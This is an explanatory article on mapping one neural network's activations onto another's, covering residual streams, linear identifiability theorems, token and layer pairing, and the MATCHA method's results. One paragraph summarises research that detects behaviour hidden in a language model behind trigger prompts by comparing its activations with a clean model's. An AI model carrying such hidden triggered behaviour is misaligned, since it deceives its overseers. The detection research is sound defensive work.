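# Mapping Activation Spaces Between Two Neural Networks

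## What it means to map one network's activations onto another's

A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Two networks given the same input compute different lists, often of different lengths, even when their outputs are similar. Mapping activation spaces means fitting a function that predicts the second network's list from the first's. The function is usually linear, and fitting it typically requires running only a few thousand inputs through both networks. Most of the difficulty is in judging what the function gets wrong and why.

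### Activations and the residual stream

Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and Gemma-2-9B, a larger one from Google, can both process the sentence "The film was a delight." Each model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns every token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Both models use the transformer architecture, which arranges these layers in blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward layer, which works on one token at a time. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 blocks and Gemma-2-9B has 42.

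An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. For language models, the activation being mapped is nearly always the residual stream, the vector that each block reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. For example, after block 8, the residual stream at the last token is that token's starting vector plus everything the first eight blocks have added at that position.

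The length of this vector is the model's hidden width, which is the same in every block. It ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Halfway through the blocks, at the last token of the film sentence, the vector has 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B. Both vectors presumably carry information about films and praise, but the individual numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

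### Why coordinate 17 has no counterpart

The 17th number in one model's activations doesn't mean the same thing as the 17th number in the other's. The models' different widths are only part of the reason, because two networks with the same architecture and training data also have this problem.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. Any two units in a layer can swap places without changing the output for any image, as long as their outgoing weights move with them. Training is therefore no more likely to put a face-detecting unit in slot 17 than in slot 212. Reordering one network's units to match another's brings the two much closer, but some units still match poorly. In the first layer, the best-matched pairs had correlations near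 1 and the worst around 0.3.

A transformer's residual stream allows far more freedom than reordering, because its activations can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour. Let R be a rotation matrix, and replace every activation x by xR. A layer that used to read the stream by computing xA now uses RᵀA instead of A. Because RRᵀ is the identity, it receives (xR)(RᵀA) = xA, as before. A layer that used to add a vector u now adds uR. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) applies such a rotation to a working 200-million-parameter model, after simplifying a normalisation step that treats coordinates separately, and finds that the loss barely changes.

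In real models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take on values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes were truly arbitrary. In the 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. *Privileged Bases* provisionally attributes them to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Models trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers learned just as well and had no such outliers in the stream, so the outliers look like a by-product of training. They would help little in matching two models, since an outlier at coordinate 17 in one gives no reason to expect one at coordinate 17 in the other.

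The same applies to directions as well as to single coordinates. A direction in activation space is a list of numbers, one per coordinate. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B has 1,536 fewer numbers than one in Gemma-2-9B, so it can't be copied across directly. If the two models had equal width, the copy would fit but would point somewhere unrelated in the second model's space.

### Probes and steering vectors

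This matters because many of the simplest interpretability tools are directions.

A probe is a direction used to read a concept from an activation by a dot product. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) built a sentiment probe by subtracting a model's average activation over 50 negative reviews from its average over 50 positive ones. It classified a new review by whether the dot product of the review's activation with this direction fell above or below the midpoint between the two groups. On 500 other reviews, this was right 92% of the time in Llama-3.2-1B and 95% in Gemma-2-9B, with each model using its own direction.

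A steering vector is a direction added to an activation to change the network's behaviour. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, made steering vectors to change the language a model replies in. For German, for example, they took the average activation on German text, subtracted the average on the matching English text, and scaled the result to length one. Adding this vector to the residual stream pushes the model toward replying in German, though none of the prompts ask for it.

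People do use one vector for both reading and steering, since the two recipes are almost the same, but this is not always wise. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a family of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for reading the concept was not the best one for steering.

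### The map and what it leaves over

Moving a direction from one model to another requires translating between their coordinate systems. The data for this is easy to collect by running the same inputs through both models.

A map takes activations from one network, the source, and predicts those of another, the target. Running both networks on n inputs and recording activations at a chosen layer and token position in each gives two matrices, X for the source and Y for the target. Each matrix has one row per input and as many columns as its network is wide. The rows are called paired activations because corresponding rows of X and Y come from the same input. This pairing is the only thing connecting the two spaces, and the inputs don't need labels. Armstrong and colleagues fitted their general-purpose maps on 5,400 ordinary questions. With Llama-3.2-1B as source and Gemma-2-9B as target, X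 is 5,400 by 2,048 and Y is 5,400 by 3,584.

The transport map is a function fitted on these pairs that predicts target activations from source activations. In its standard form it is linear with an offset:

y ≈ xW + b

Here x is one source activation written as a row, W is a matrix with one row per source coordinate and one column per target coordinate, and b is a constant vector with one entry per target coordinate. (Papers that write activations as columns put the matrix on the left, but the map is the same.) For the Llama–Gemma pair, W has about 7.3 million entries. Each column of W contains the weights used to predict one target coordinate. For example, coordinate 17 of Gemma has no counterpart in Llama, but a weighted sum of all 2,048 Llama coordinates plus a constant may still predict it.

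The map's prediction for an input is ŷ = xW + b. The transport residual, y − ŷ, is the target's actual activation minus that prediction. Each input has its own residual, which is a vector in the target's space.

The residual can be large because the target computes something the source doesn't, because the source holds the information in a form that no linear function can convert, or because the inputs used for fitting were nothing like the current input. The size of the residual alone can't distinguish these cases. Some residual can also come from a difference in width. A linear map out of a 2,048-dimensional space can only produce predictions that vary along at most 2,048 dimensions, so if Gemma's activations vary along more than that, some residual is guaranteed no matter how good the fit is.

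A map fitted from Llama to Gemma works only in that direction. Mapping Gemma to Llama requires fitting a second map with the inputs and targets swapped, as Sadeghi and Becker did for each of their pairs. When the two networks have different widths, the first map has no inverse.

### "Transport" and "residual"

Both words have a second meaning in the same literature.

"Transport" can mean carrying something from one network to another through a fitted map. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026), for example, carries over a change to a model's weights. The word can also refer to optimal transport, the mathematical theory of the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution into another. Some methods for matching networks use that theory, but fitting y ≈ xW + b does not.

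In statistics, a "residual" is a prediction error, but the word also appears in "residual stream". If a paragraph uses both senses, "the residual at layer 20" could mean either the whole activation or the part of it that a map did not predict.

Papers on cross-model maps usually call the transport residual the "reconstruction error" or just the "residual". *Beckmann World Models* (2026) uses "transport residual" for something different, a term in the training loss of a system that predicts the outcome of an action.

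### What people want from a map

The most practical aim is to reuse a tool, such as a probe or steering vector, across models. Researchers typically build these tools from labelled examples inside one model and start again when the next model comes out. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, argue that this repeated work grows with the pace of open-weight releases. Armstrong and colleagues avoid it by mapping a direction from the source model into the target and using it there. Sudakov and colleagues map the source's activations instead, so that a hallucination probe built for the target can score them. Both methods require access to the internal activations of both models, which rules out models available only through an API.

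A second aim is to find out whether two models represent the same things. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked whether the differences between two separately trained networks are real or only apparent. If a simple map turns one network's activations into the other's, the networks differ largely in their choice of coordinates. This bears on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that models trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

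How much such a result means depends on how much freedom the map had. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list six kinds of transformation that researchers have allowed between equivalent representations. The strictest allows only a reordering of the neurons, and the loosest allows any invertible linear change plus a shift. Under the loosest standard, even a perfect fit can show nothing about the networks. If the activations have more dimensions than there are inputs, a linear map can generally match any target activations on those inputs exactly, including random ones.

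The third aim is to study the residual, the part of the activations that the map fails to reproduce. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for behaviour that somebody has hidden in a model and that appears only on certain trigger prompts. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then search for prompts on which the two models' activations no longer match. Their "map" is an entire fine-tuned network rather than a matrix, but the same reasoning applies. Harmless text contains no triggers, so the clean model never learns to imitate how the suspect model responds to them.

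### Where the method came from

Researchers were mapping between embedding spaces before the transformer existed. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) used word embeddings, vectors that a small network assigns to words based on the words that appear near them. They trained English and Spanish embeddings separately, paired the 5,000 most frequent English words with their translations, and fitted a matrix from the English space to the Spanish one by least squares. The spaces could differ in size, and one of their best English–Spanish maps went from 800 dimensions to 200. To translate a new word, they mapped its vector and looked up the nearest Spanish one. With embeddings trained on billions of words, the correct translation came first for 53% of test words and was among the top five for 75%. The abstract's better-known figure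 of almost 90% applies only to the roughly half of words whose mapped vector landed close to some Spanish word. They used that closeness as a confidence score, which, unlike a residual, can be computed without knowing the right answer.

Mikolov and colleagues attribute the success to the fact that languages describe the same world, so words for numbers or animals are arranged similarly in both spaces. But the similarity has limits. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) shows that maps fitted separately around different words differ, so the relation between the two languages is not a single linear map.

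Soon after, Lenc and Vedaldi used a learned linear layer to join the first part of one image network to the last part of another. Li and colleagues predicted each unit of one image network from a handful of units in another. They found that the networks had learned many of the same low-dimensional subspaces, but the units spanning those subspaces differed between networks.

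## Why a linear map between two networks can exist

Each network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. This is the main reason to expect that a matrix can turn one network's activations into another's, even though the two are trained independently. Under certain conditions, one can prove that two networks differ only in this arbitrary choice of coordinates.

### A free choice of basis

Later layers can undo more than a rotation of the residual stream. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) points out that if the next layer multiplies an activation x by weights A, one can replace x with xM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix M, without changing the result. M can stretch as well as rotate. For example, it could double coordinate 17 while the next layer halves every weight that multiplies that coordinate.

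The training loss is computed from the network's outputs, which are the same for every M, so the loss can't determine M. M depends instead on the random starting weights and the optimiser, and it differs between runs. If two runs learned the same computation in different bases, M would be the linear map between their activation spaces.

Networks with linearly related activations can compute the same function. Anyone fitting a map needs the converse, that networks computing the same function have linearly related activations. The converse is harder to prove and does not hold in general.

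### The linear identifiability theorem

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models give the same output probabilities for every input, a linear map relates their last activations before the output, provided the inputs and possible answers are varied enough. Their theorem covers models that score each possible answer by a dot product, which includes most language models and image classifiers.

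In a language model, the possible answers are the tokens in its vocabulary. Let x be the source's last activation for some input, and let the source have a vector uₜ for each token t. The token's score, or logit, is x·uₜ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(x·uₜ) / (sum of exp(x·uₛ) over all tokens s)

The target has the same form, with last activation y and token vectors vₜ. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) gives a unified version of the theorem. Suppose the two models have the same width d and vocabulary, and their token probabilities match on every input. If one of them also meets a "diversity condition", there is an invertible matrix W such that y = xW for every input. The layers that compute x and y can have entirely different architectures.

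The diversity condition requires both the model's activations and the differences between its token vectors to span all d dimensions. The condition uses differences because adding one fixed vector to every token vector changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the differences all lay in a plane, the activation could move perpendicular to that plane without changing any probability, so the outputs would carry no information about that component of the activation.

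To get d independent differences, a model needs at least d + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 meets this requirement because it has about 50,000 tokens, many times its width. An image classifier with ten classes can meet it only if its last activation has nine numbers or fewer.

The proof is short. Suppose that after "The film was a", both models give "delight" a probability of 6% and "bore" 2%. The ratio is 3 in both. Within each model the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, so taking logarithms gives

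x·(u_delight − u_bore) = log 3 = y·(v_delight − v_bore)

An equation like this holds for every input and every pair of tokens.

Now keep "bore" as the reference and choose d other tokens whose differences from it are linearly independent in the target. The diversity condition guarantees that they exist. Write the source's differences as the columns of a d × d matrix U, and the target's as the columns of V. The d equations become one:

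xU = yV

V has an inverse because its columns are independent, so

y = xUV⁻¹

This is the map, with W = UV⁻¹. U and V contain only token vectors, which don't depend on the input, so the same W works for every input.

We still need to show that W is invertible. The diversity condition guarantees that some d inputs have linearly independent target activations. If Y is the matrix with these activations as its rows, and X is the matrix with the matching source activations as its rows, then Y = XW. Y has rank d, and a product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, so W also has rank d and is invertible.

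### When the outputs are only close

Two separately trained models never give exactly equal probabilities. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each input, it averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the tokens, weighting each token by its probability under one of the models. It is zero when the models agree exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the models' activations are nearly linearly related.

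Their proof builds a counterexample, which is easiest to see with a width of 2 and four tokens. The tokens' vectors have length ρ and point east, north, west and south. Each input's activation has length one and points in the same direction as the vector of the token the model predicts. A copy of the model swaps the vectors of the west and south tokens and moves the activations to match. Activations that pointed west now point south, those that pointed south now point west, and the rest are unchanged.

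Both models predict the same token for every input and assign it the same probability. They differ only in the low probabilities they assign to some of the other tokens. As ρ grows, the predicted token takes nearly all the probability and the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. The activations don't depend on ρ, so the difference between them doesn't change.

No linear map connects them, even with an offset. A map of the form xW + b always sends the midpoint of two activations to the midpoint of their images. In the original, the centre is the midpoint of east and west, and also of north and south. In the copy, those two pairs have become east and south, and north and west, whose midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre. The map would have to send one point to two places. (The published proof uses a continuity argument instead.)

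In a simulation of this kind, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for an exact linear relation and 0 for none, never rose above 0.001.

The identifiability proof relies on log-ratios of probabilities, in which a one-in-a-billion token counts as much as a likely one. KL divergence gives the rare token almost no weight. Two language models can therefore have very different geometry even if they agree on nearly every token they would ever produce and both have a training loss arbitrarily close to the minimum.

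Nielsen and colleagues also looked for this in trained networks. They repeatedly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier's last activation had only two numbers. Each class formed a cluster, but the order of the clusters could change between runs. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, yet their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

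This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't guarantee a linear map. It is weaker evidence for the theorem itself, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which isn't small. Two dimensions are also few for ten classes, and a wider layer might allow less of this kind of rearrangement.

A stricter measure of closeness between two models does limit how much their activations can differ. Nielsen and colleagues define a "log-likelihood variance distance", which compares the models' log-probabilities after rescaling them by how much they vary, without discounting unlikely tokens. If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε, where d is the width of the activations. This bound is informative only when it is below 1. For Llama-3.2-1B, whose width is 2,048, ε must therefore be below about 0.00024.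 For the CIFAR-10 networks, with d = 2, it would have to be below 0.25, but the measured distance was about 1.55.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, the follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), uses a simpler measure called the logit distance, which is the root-mean-square difference between two models' logits after centring each model's logits on zero. A small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation, though the guarantee weakens if the logits barely vary along some dimension.

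The follow-up also shows that KL divergence can bound the logit distance if neither model ever gives a token a probability below τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so that factor is at least 23 million. For a KL divergence of 0.001, the bound on the squared distance would be at least 23,000, which is too loose to be useful.

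This affects distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs, usually by minimising KL divergence. In the follow-up's experiments with image models, students trained that way lost concepts that a linear probe could detect in the teacher, while students trained to minimise logit distance kept them better.

### When the map may be a rotation

The matrix W in the theorem can stretch and shear. The claim that the map is a rotation is much stronger, because a rotation preserves all lengths and angles. There are two quite different arguments for expecting a rotation.

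One argument starts from normalisation. Most transformer blocks normalise the residual stream before using it. In Llama and Gemma, RMSNorm does this by rescaling each activation to a fixed length, which removes most of the freedom to change basis.

Suppose M doubles the first of two coordinates. No single matrix folded into the next layer's weights can undo this after RMSNorm. M changes (1, 0) to (2, 0), but RMSNorm gives both the same output. M leaves (0, 1) unchanged. The correcting matrix must therefore leave both axes unchanged, which makes it the identity. But M also changes (1, 1) to (2, 1), which points in a new direction, so the identity doesn't correct it.

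*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* proves that, in general, the next layer can undo M for every activation only if M is a rotation or reflection times a single scale factor. LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, allows one extra shift, but that shift does not reach the later layers. A linear rewriting of such a model therefore cannot change the angles that its layers use.

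This argument covers only rewriting one model without changing its function. It does not show that two independently trained models, such as Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.2-1B, differ by a rotation, because neither is a rewrite of the other. The angles between vectors are fixed within each model but could differ between models. Two sets of vectors differ by a rotation and a scale factor exactly when their pairwise inner products agree up to a constant factor. The paper's steering experiments suggest that this holds roughly for many pairs of models. The paper's explanation is that models of the same world learn the same relations among concepts, but this is a conjecture.

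The other argument is about the training objective. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. In the version they analyse, a network is trained to give the same activation to two inputs that represent the same thing, such as two captions of one photograph. An additional requirement stops it from giving every input the same activation. In the clearest case, called whitening, every coordinate of the activation must have variance one and no two coordinates may be correlated.

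Whitening rules out stretching. If x is whitened, the covariance matrix of xM is MᵀM, which is the identity only when M is a rotation or reflection.

Two such networks, one trained on images and the other on text, solve the same problem in terms of scenes if each image or text determines its scene and both sets of training pairs link the same scenes equally often. They therefore have the same set of solutions. Balestriero and LeCun show that these solutions are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix recording how often scenes are paired. If the last eigenvalue the network keeps differs from the next one, the solution is unique up to rotation, so the two networks' solutions can differ only by a rotation.

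If the two sets of pairs link scenes differently, the mismatch after the best rotation is at most proportional to the difference between the two matrices divided by the gap. A network can also use some dimensions for details of its own medium, such as a caption's wording. If it uses r dimensions this way, the mean squared error is at least 2r even after the best rotation.

Real networks are still far from the ideal case. In one of Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, with 29,000 training photographs and five captions for each, a fitted rotation matched 4.4% of test images to the right caption out of 1,000. That is 44 times the rate expected by chance, but an exact rotation would have matched nearly all of them.

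The result also depends on the exact objective. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that for a JEPA with a learned predictor and no whitening, any invertible linear change to the activations can leave a perfect loss unchanged. Next-token prediction, the objective used to train most language models, also determines the last activation at best up to an invertible linear map.

### What the theorems leave open

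The theorems barely apply to a pair like Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B. The models have different vocabularies, so the condition of equal probabilities on every token is undefined for them. Their widths also differ. Under the diversity condition, a table of log-ratios over all inputs and tokens has a rank equal to the model's width, so two models of different widths can't both meet the condition and have equal outputs. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marconato and colleagues have extended the theorem to unequal widths, but that the linear relation then holds only on a subspace. Balestriero and LeCun's rotation theorem also assumes equal widths.

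The case for a linear map is even harder to make for middle layers, where most people fit their maps. The proof above works because only a dot product separates the last activation from the output, whereas many nonlinear layers follow a middle activation. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows that even networks without nonlinear layers can have identical outputs but different hidden activations, which affects what a linear probe can read from them. For example, a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can compute anything without affecting the output.

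Positive results exist for hidden layers, but they require strong conditions. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) covers feed-forward networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It proves that the function such a network computes usually determines its hidden layers, up to reordering and positive rescaling of units. The result applies to two networks only if their outputs are exactly equal, and it excludes exceptional settings of the weights.

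Nelson and colleagues prove a result that also applies to language models. If training determines the outputs, and the later layers roughly preserve small distances, then training also determines a middle layer up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus some error. The bound on this error is proportional to √(2L + L²), where L measures how much the later layers distort distances. The square root is already 0.14 at 1% distortion and 0.46 at 10%. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure in a real network.

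Finally, all the exact theorems assume perfect training. But in experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that separately trained networks came closer to a linear relation as data, network size and training time increased. Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar trend on a toy classification task when they widened the hidden layers from 16 units to 256. No theorem guarantees a nearly linear relation between a particular pair of imperfectly trained models, so the practical test is to fit a map and measure its error on new inputs.

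## Choosing the inputs, the token position and the layers

Anyone fitting a map must first choose which texts to run through both networks, which token position to record, how to scale the activations and which layers to pair. Different choices can give quite different maps between the same two models.

### Which inputs

A general collection of prompts is enough to fit a map. *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) copied adapters, small trained modules that edit activations, from one language model to another. It fitted its maps on 1,030 prompts from LIMA, a small dataset of varied instructions. These include a question about how a minimum differs from an infimum and a request for an email inviting friends to a book club. Variety matters because the fit can only capture how the two networks correspond along directions in which the source's activations vary, so a map fitted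 on cooking questions may fail on computer code.

With one activation per prompt, 1,030 prompts give 1,030 rows, fewer than the 2,048 coordinates of Llama-3.2-1B. A perfect fit to these prompts would therefore be no evidence that the map works on new ones. Recording every token would give 51,500 rows at 50 tokens per prompt. But tokens from the same prompt share most of their context, so these rows provide less information than 51,500 separate prompts would.

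The inputs should be split into three parts: one to fit the map, one to choose settings such as the layer pairing, and one to measure the final error. Sudakov and colleagues divided LIMA's 1,030 training conversations between the first two parts and used its 300 test prompts for the third. All tokens from the same prompt should go into the same part. Otherwise the test set contains near-copies of the fitting data, and the measured error is too small.

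### Which token position

Both activations in a pair should come from the same point in the text. This is easy when the two models share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses two such models, the recurrent network RWKV-4-Raven-7B and the transformer Tulu-Pythia-6.9b. Both also have 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, so every position in every block has an obvious counterpart in the other model.

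Models from different families usually have different tokenizers. If one tokenizer keeps "delight" as a single token and another splits it into "del" and "ight", later positions no longer match. Wang et al. and Sudakov et al. both avoid this by using only the last token of each prompt. Every prompt has one, and in most language models it is the only position with access to the whole prompt.

Using only the last token gives fewer rows, and the map may not hold at other positions. In a chat prompt, the last token is also often a formatting marker rather than a word.

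Some information may also be easier to read at tokens before the last one. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) trained probes to read a person's role in sentences about pairs such as doctor and nurse, then tested them on pairs left out of training, such as driver and passenger. At the token naming the person, probes on the residual stream were right 59% to 64% of the time in three models, where chance is 50%. At the end of the sentence they were right only 28% of the time, which means the learned direction pointed the wrong way for the new pairs. Each test used a single model, but the results suggest that a map fitted only on last tokens could miss a direction that is useful earlier in the sentence.

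One alternative is to keep only the positions where both tokenizers end a token at the same character. In the example above, this pairs "ight" with "delight", since both models have then read the whole word. The matching needs care when the tokenizers treat spaces or accents differently. Another option is to average each model's activations over the whole prompt. This needs no matching, but it mixes activations from different words, and a map fitted on averages may not work well on single tokens.

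### Centring and scaling

Centring subtracts each network's average activation, computed on the fitting data. This has the same effect as including the offset b in y ≈ xW + b. Without centring or an offset, the map must send zero to zero, so W has to account for the difference between the two averages as well as for how the activations vary. Command-V's maps have no offset.

Scaling is a bigger decision, because least squares minimises the total squared error and so gives more weight to coordinates that vary more. If 2,047 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 20, that one accounts for 16% of the total variance. With ten such coordinates, the share is 66%, and the fit depends mostly on them. If a coordinate is large but nearly constant, centring alone solves the problem.

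Kotama and colleagues standardise each coordinate separately in each layer, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives every coordinate equal weight, including any that hold mostly noise. Sudakov and colleagues instead compute one mean and one standard deviation for a whole layer. This stops layers with large activations from dominating a map trained on all layers at once, but a coordinate 20 times larger than its neighbours stays 20 times larger.

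A third option is to scale each activation to length one, as *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) does for the target. The map then learns only the activation's direction. This may be enough for reading a concept, but the length matters if the prediction is inserted back into the running target. If the next block adds a vector of length 10, it changes the direction of an activation of length 100 by at most about 6 degrees, but it swamps an activation of length 1. The study therefore tests replacing the target's activation with the prediction both with and without restoring the usual length.

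Whatever the method, the means and scales should come from the fitting data alone and stay fixed afterwards. Computing them on all the data would leak information from the test set.

### Pairing layers by rule

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Llama-3.2-3B has 28, so their layers can't all be paired one to one. The usual rule pairs layers at the same relative depth. For target layer t, the source layer is

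s = ⌊(Lₛ / Lₜ) · t⌋

where Lₛ and Lₜ are the numbers of layers in the source and target, counting starts at 0, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With the 28-layer model as target, layer 14 gets source layer 16/28 × 14 = 8. Layer 15 gives 8.57, which also rounds down to 8, so two target layers share one source layer. In the other direction the rule skips some source layers.

Command-V uses the same formula but starts from the layers of the donor, the model whose adapters it copies. Wang and colleagues justify this by observing that similar processing tends to happen at similar relative depths, so the second layer of a shallow network resembles the fourth layer of one twice as deep.

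In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), Wolfram and Schein compared which texts each model's activations place close together. Layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, gave neighbours similar to those from layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. This fits the rule of matching layers by relative depth well. Layer 10 of Llama also resembled layer 20 of Gemma, though the rule would pair it with layer 13, so the depth correspondence is only approximate.

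A different rule counts backwards from the output, pairing the last layers with each other, then the second-to-last, and so on. Sudakov and colleagues attribute it to Cache-to-Cache, a method for passing stored attention data between models. It works for every target layer only when the source is at least as deep as the target. The two rules differ most in the early layers, as this table shows for a 28-layer source and a 16-layer target:

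| Target layer | Source layer by relative depth | Source layer counting backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 8 | 14 | 20 |
| 12 | 21 | 24 |
| 15 | 26 | 27 |

### Pairing layers by search

Another option is to fit a map for every combination of layers and keep the best one. Models with 16 and 28 layers have 448 combinations, but each map is quick to fit. Wang and colleagues took an average of 6 seconds on a laptop processor to fit maps in both directions for 14 to 18 layer pairs.

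It is hard to define the "best" pair of layers. When Wang and colleagues chose the pairs with the lowest squared error, nearly every donor layer was matched to one of the recipient's earliest layers, and the copied adapters worked poorly. They attribute the matches to later layers being harder to predict. Early activations also tend to be smaller, which in itself lowers the squared error. And if many prompts end with the same token, its activation barely differs between them in the first few layers, so even a constant prediction does well. It is safer to compare the error with the target's variance, or to measure performance on the intended task using validation data.

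### MATCHA: learning a soft pairing

A soft pairing predicts each target layer from a weighted mixture of source layers. Sudakov and colleagues learn the weights with MATCHA, which combines a layer map that mixes the source layers and a feature map that converts the mixture to the target's coordinates.

The layer map uses cross-attention. Each target layer t has a learned vector q(t), called a query, which is the same for all inputs. Each source layer s has a key k(s), computed by multiplying its activation x(s) by a learned matrix. The weight on source layer s is

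α(t, s) = exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d) / (sum of the same expression over all source layers)

where d is the length of the queries and keys. (A tuned temperature setting also adjusts how concentrated the weights are.) For a 16-layer source and a 28-layer target, the weights form a 28 × 16 table in which each row sums to 1. The table can change from prompt to prompt because the keys depend on the source's activations.

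The feature map multiplies a mixture over the source layers, x̃(t) = Σₛ α(t, s)x(s), by a matrix W to give z(t). The prediction is z(t) + F(z(t)), where F is a small two-layer network. W and F are the same for every layer, whereas Command-V fits a separate matrix for each pair of layers.

Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on LIMA for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and 16 to 36 layers. One of their main scores is recall@1, the share of test prompts whose predicted activation is closer to their own real target activation than to any other prompt's. Random guessing among 300 prompts would score 0.003.

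| Method | Equal depth | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| Relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Command-V | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 |

Precision@1 reverses the search, going from the real activation to the nearest prediction. MATCHA scored about 0.96, relative depth 0.86 to 0.92, and Command-V 0.40 to 0.52.

The relative-depth and Command-V rows use the same layer pairing, but the relative-depth version uses MATCHA's feature map and training, so the gap between them comes from how the features are converted and fitted. Only the gap between MATCHA and relative depth measures the benefit of learning the layer map. That gap is about 0.1 on recall, but only 0.008 to 0.014 on a score computed after converting the activations into next-token predictions, so much of the improvement may have little effect on the target model's output.

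The averages also hide some reversals. Command-V had the best recall on seven of the 42 pairs, including 0.904 from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B.

### Bands of source layers

The learned weights mostly lie near the relative-depth line, but each target layer's weights spread over a band of neighbouring source layers. When the models have different depths, the line also bends around the middle layers. Pairs that include Gemma show a less clear pattern and also score lower.

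The structure of the residual stream suggests a band, since neighbouring activations differ only by what one block adds. An equal mixture of the activations after blocks 8 and 9 is the activation after block 8 plus half of what block 9 adds. This mixture can approximate a target layer whose processing has reached a point between the two source layers, even if the target doesn't combine separate computations from several depths.

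Sudakov and colleagues then kept only the largest weight in each row, leaving each target layer with a single source layer. Every retrieval score fell substantially. Keeping more layers helped, but no restricted version matched the full map. This test probably exaggerates the need for several layers, because the feature map was trained on mixtures of layers but tested on single ones. The relative-depth version is a fairer comparison because it used single source layers throughout training, though its pairing is fixed. An even fairer test would learn the best single source layer for each target layer and train the feature map with it.

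It is also unclear how much the weights need to change between prompts. Versions trained with fixed weights did worse on average. But Sudakov and colleagues also trained MATCHA normally and then replaced its weights with their average over validation prompts. This fixed map had the lowest squared error on 21 of the 42 pairs, against 15 for the full method. It failed badly on other pairs, such as Qwen2.5-3B to Gemma-2-2B, where its recall was 0.278, compared with 0.782 for the full method.

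### Uneven transfer between pairs

Better retrieval did not reliably make tools transfer better. In one test, Sudakov and colleagues applied the target's hallucination probe to mapped source activations. They measured the probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Average AUC in the three groups of pairs ranged from 0.66 to 0.69 for MATCHA and from 0.65 to 0.66 for relative depth. MATCHA was the best of the 11 methods and variants on only nine individual pairs. From Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.622, below relative depth's 0.683.

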